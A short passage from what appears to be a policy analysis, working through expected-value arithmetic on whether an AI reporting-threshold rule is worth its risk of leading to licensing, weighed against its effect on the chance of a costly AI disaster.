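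A decision about a modest rule should therefore count both the risk of heavier regulation and the risk of an AI disaster. In the earlier example, a reporting threshold raised the chance of licensing by four percentage points, at an expected cost of $2 billion. Suppose the threshold also lowered the chance of a $500 billion AI disaster from 5% to 4.5%. That reduction would be worth $2.5 billion, so the rule would be worth adopting on these two effects alone. If the threshold lowered the chance only to 4.7%, the benefit would be $1.5 billion, and the expected cost of licensing would be reason enough to reject the rule unless it had other benefits.
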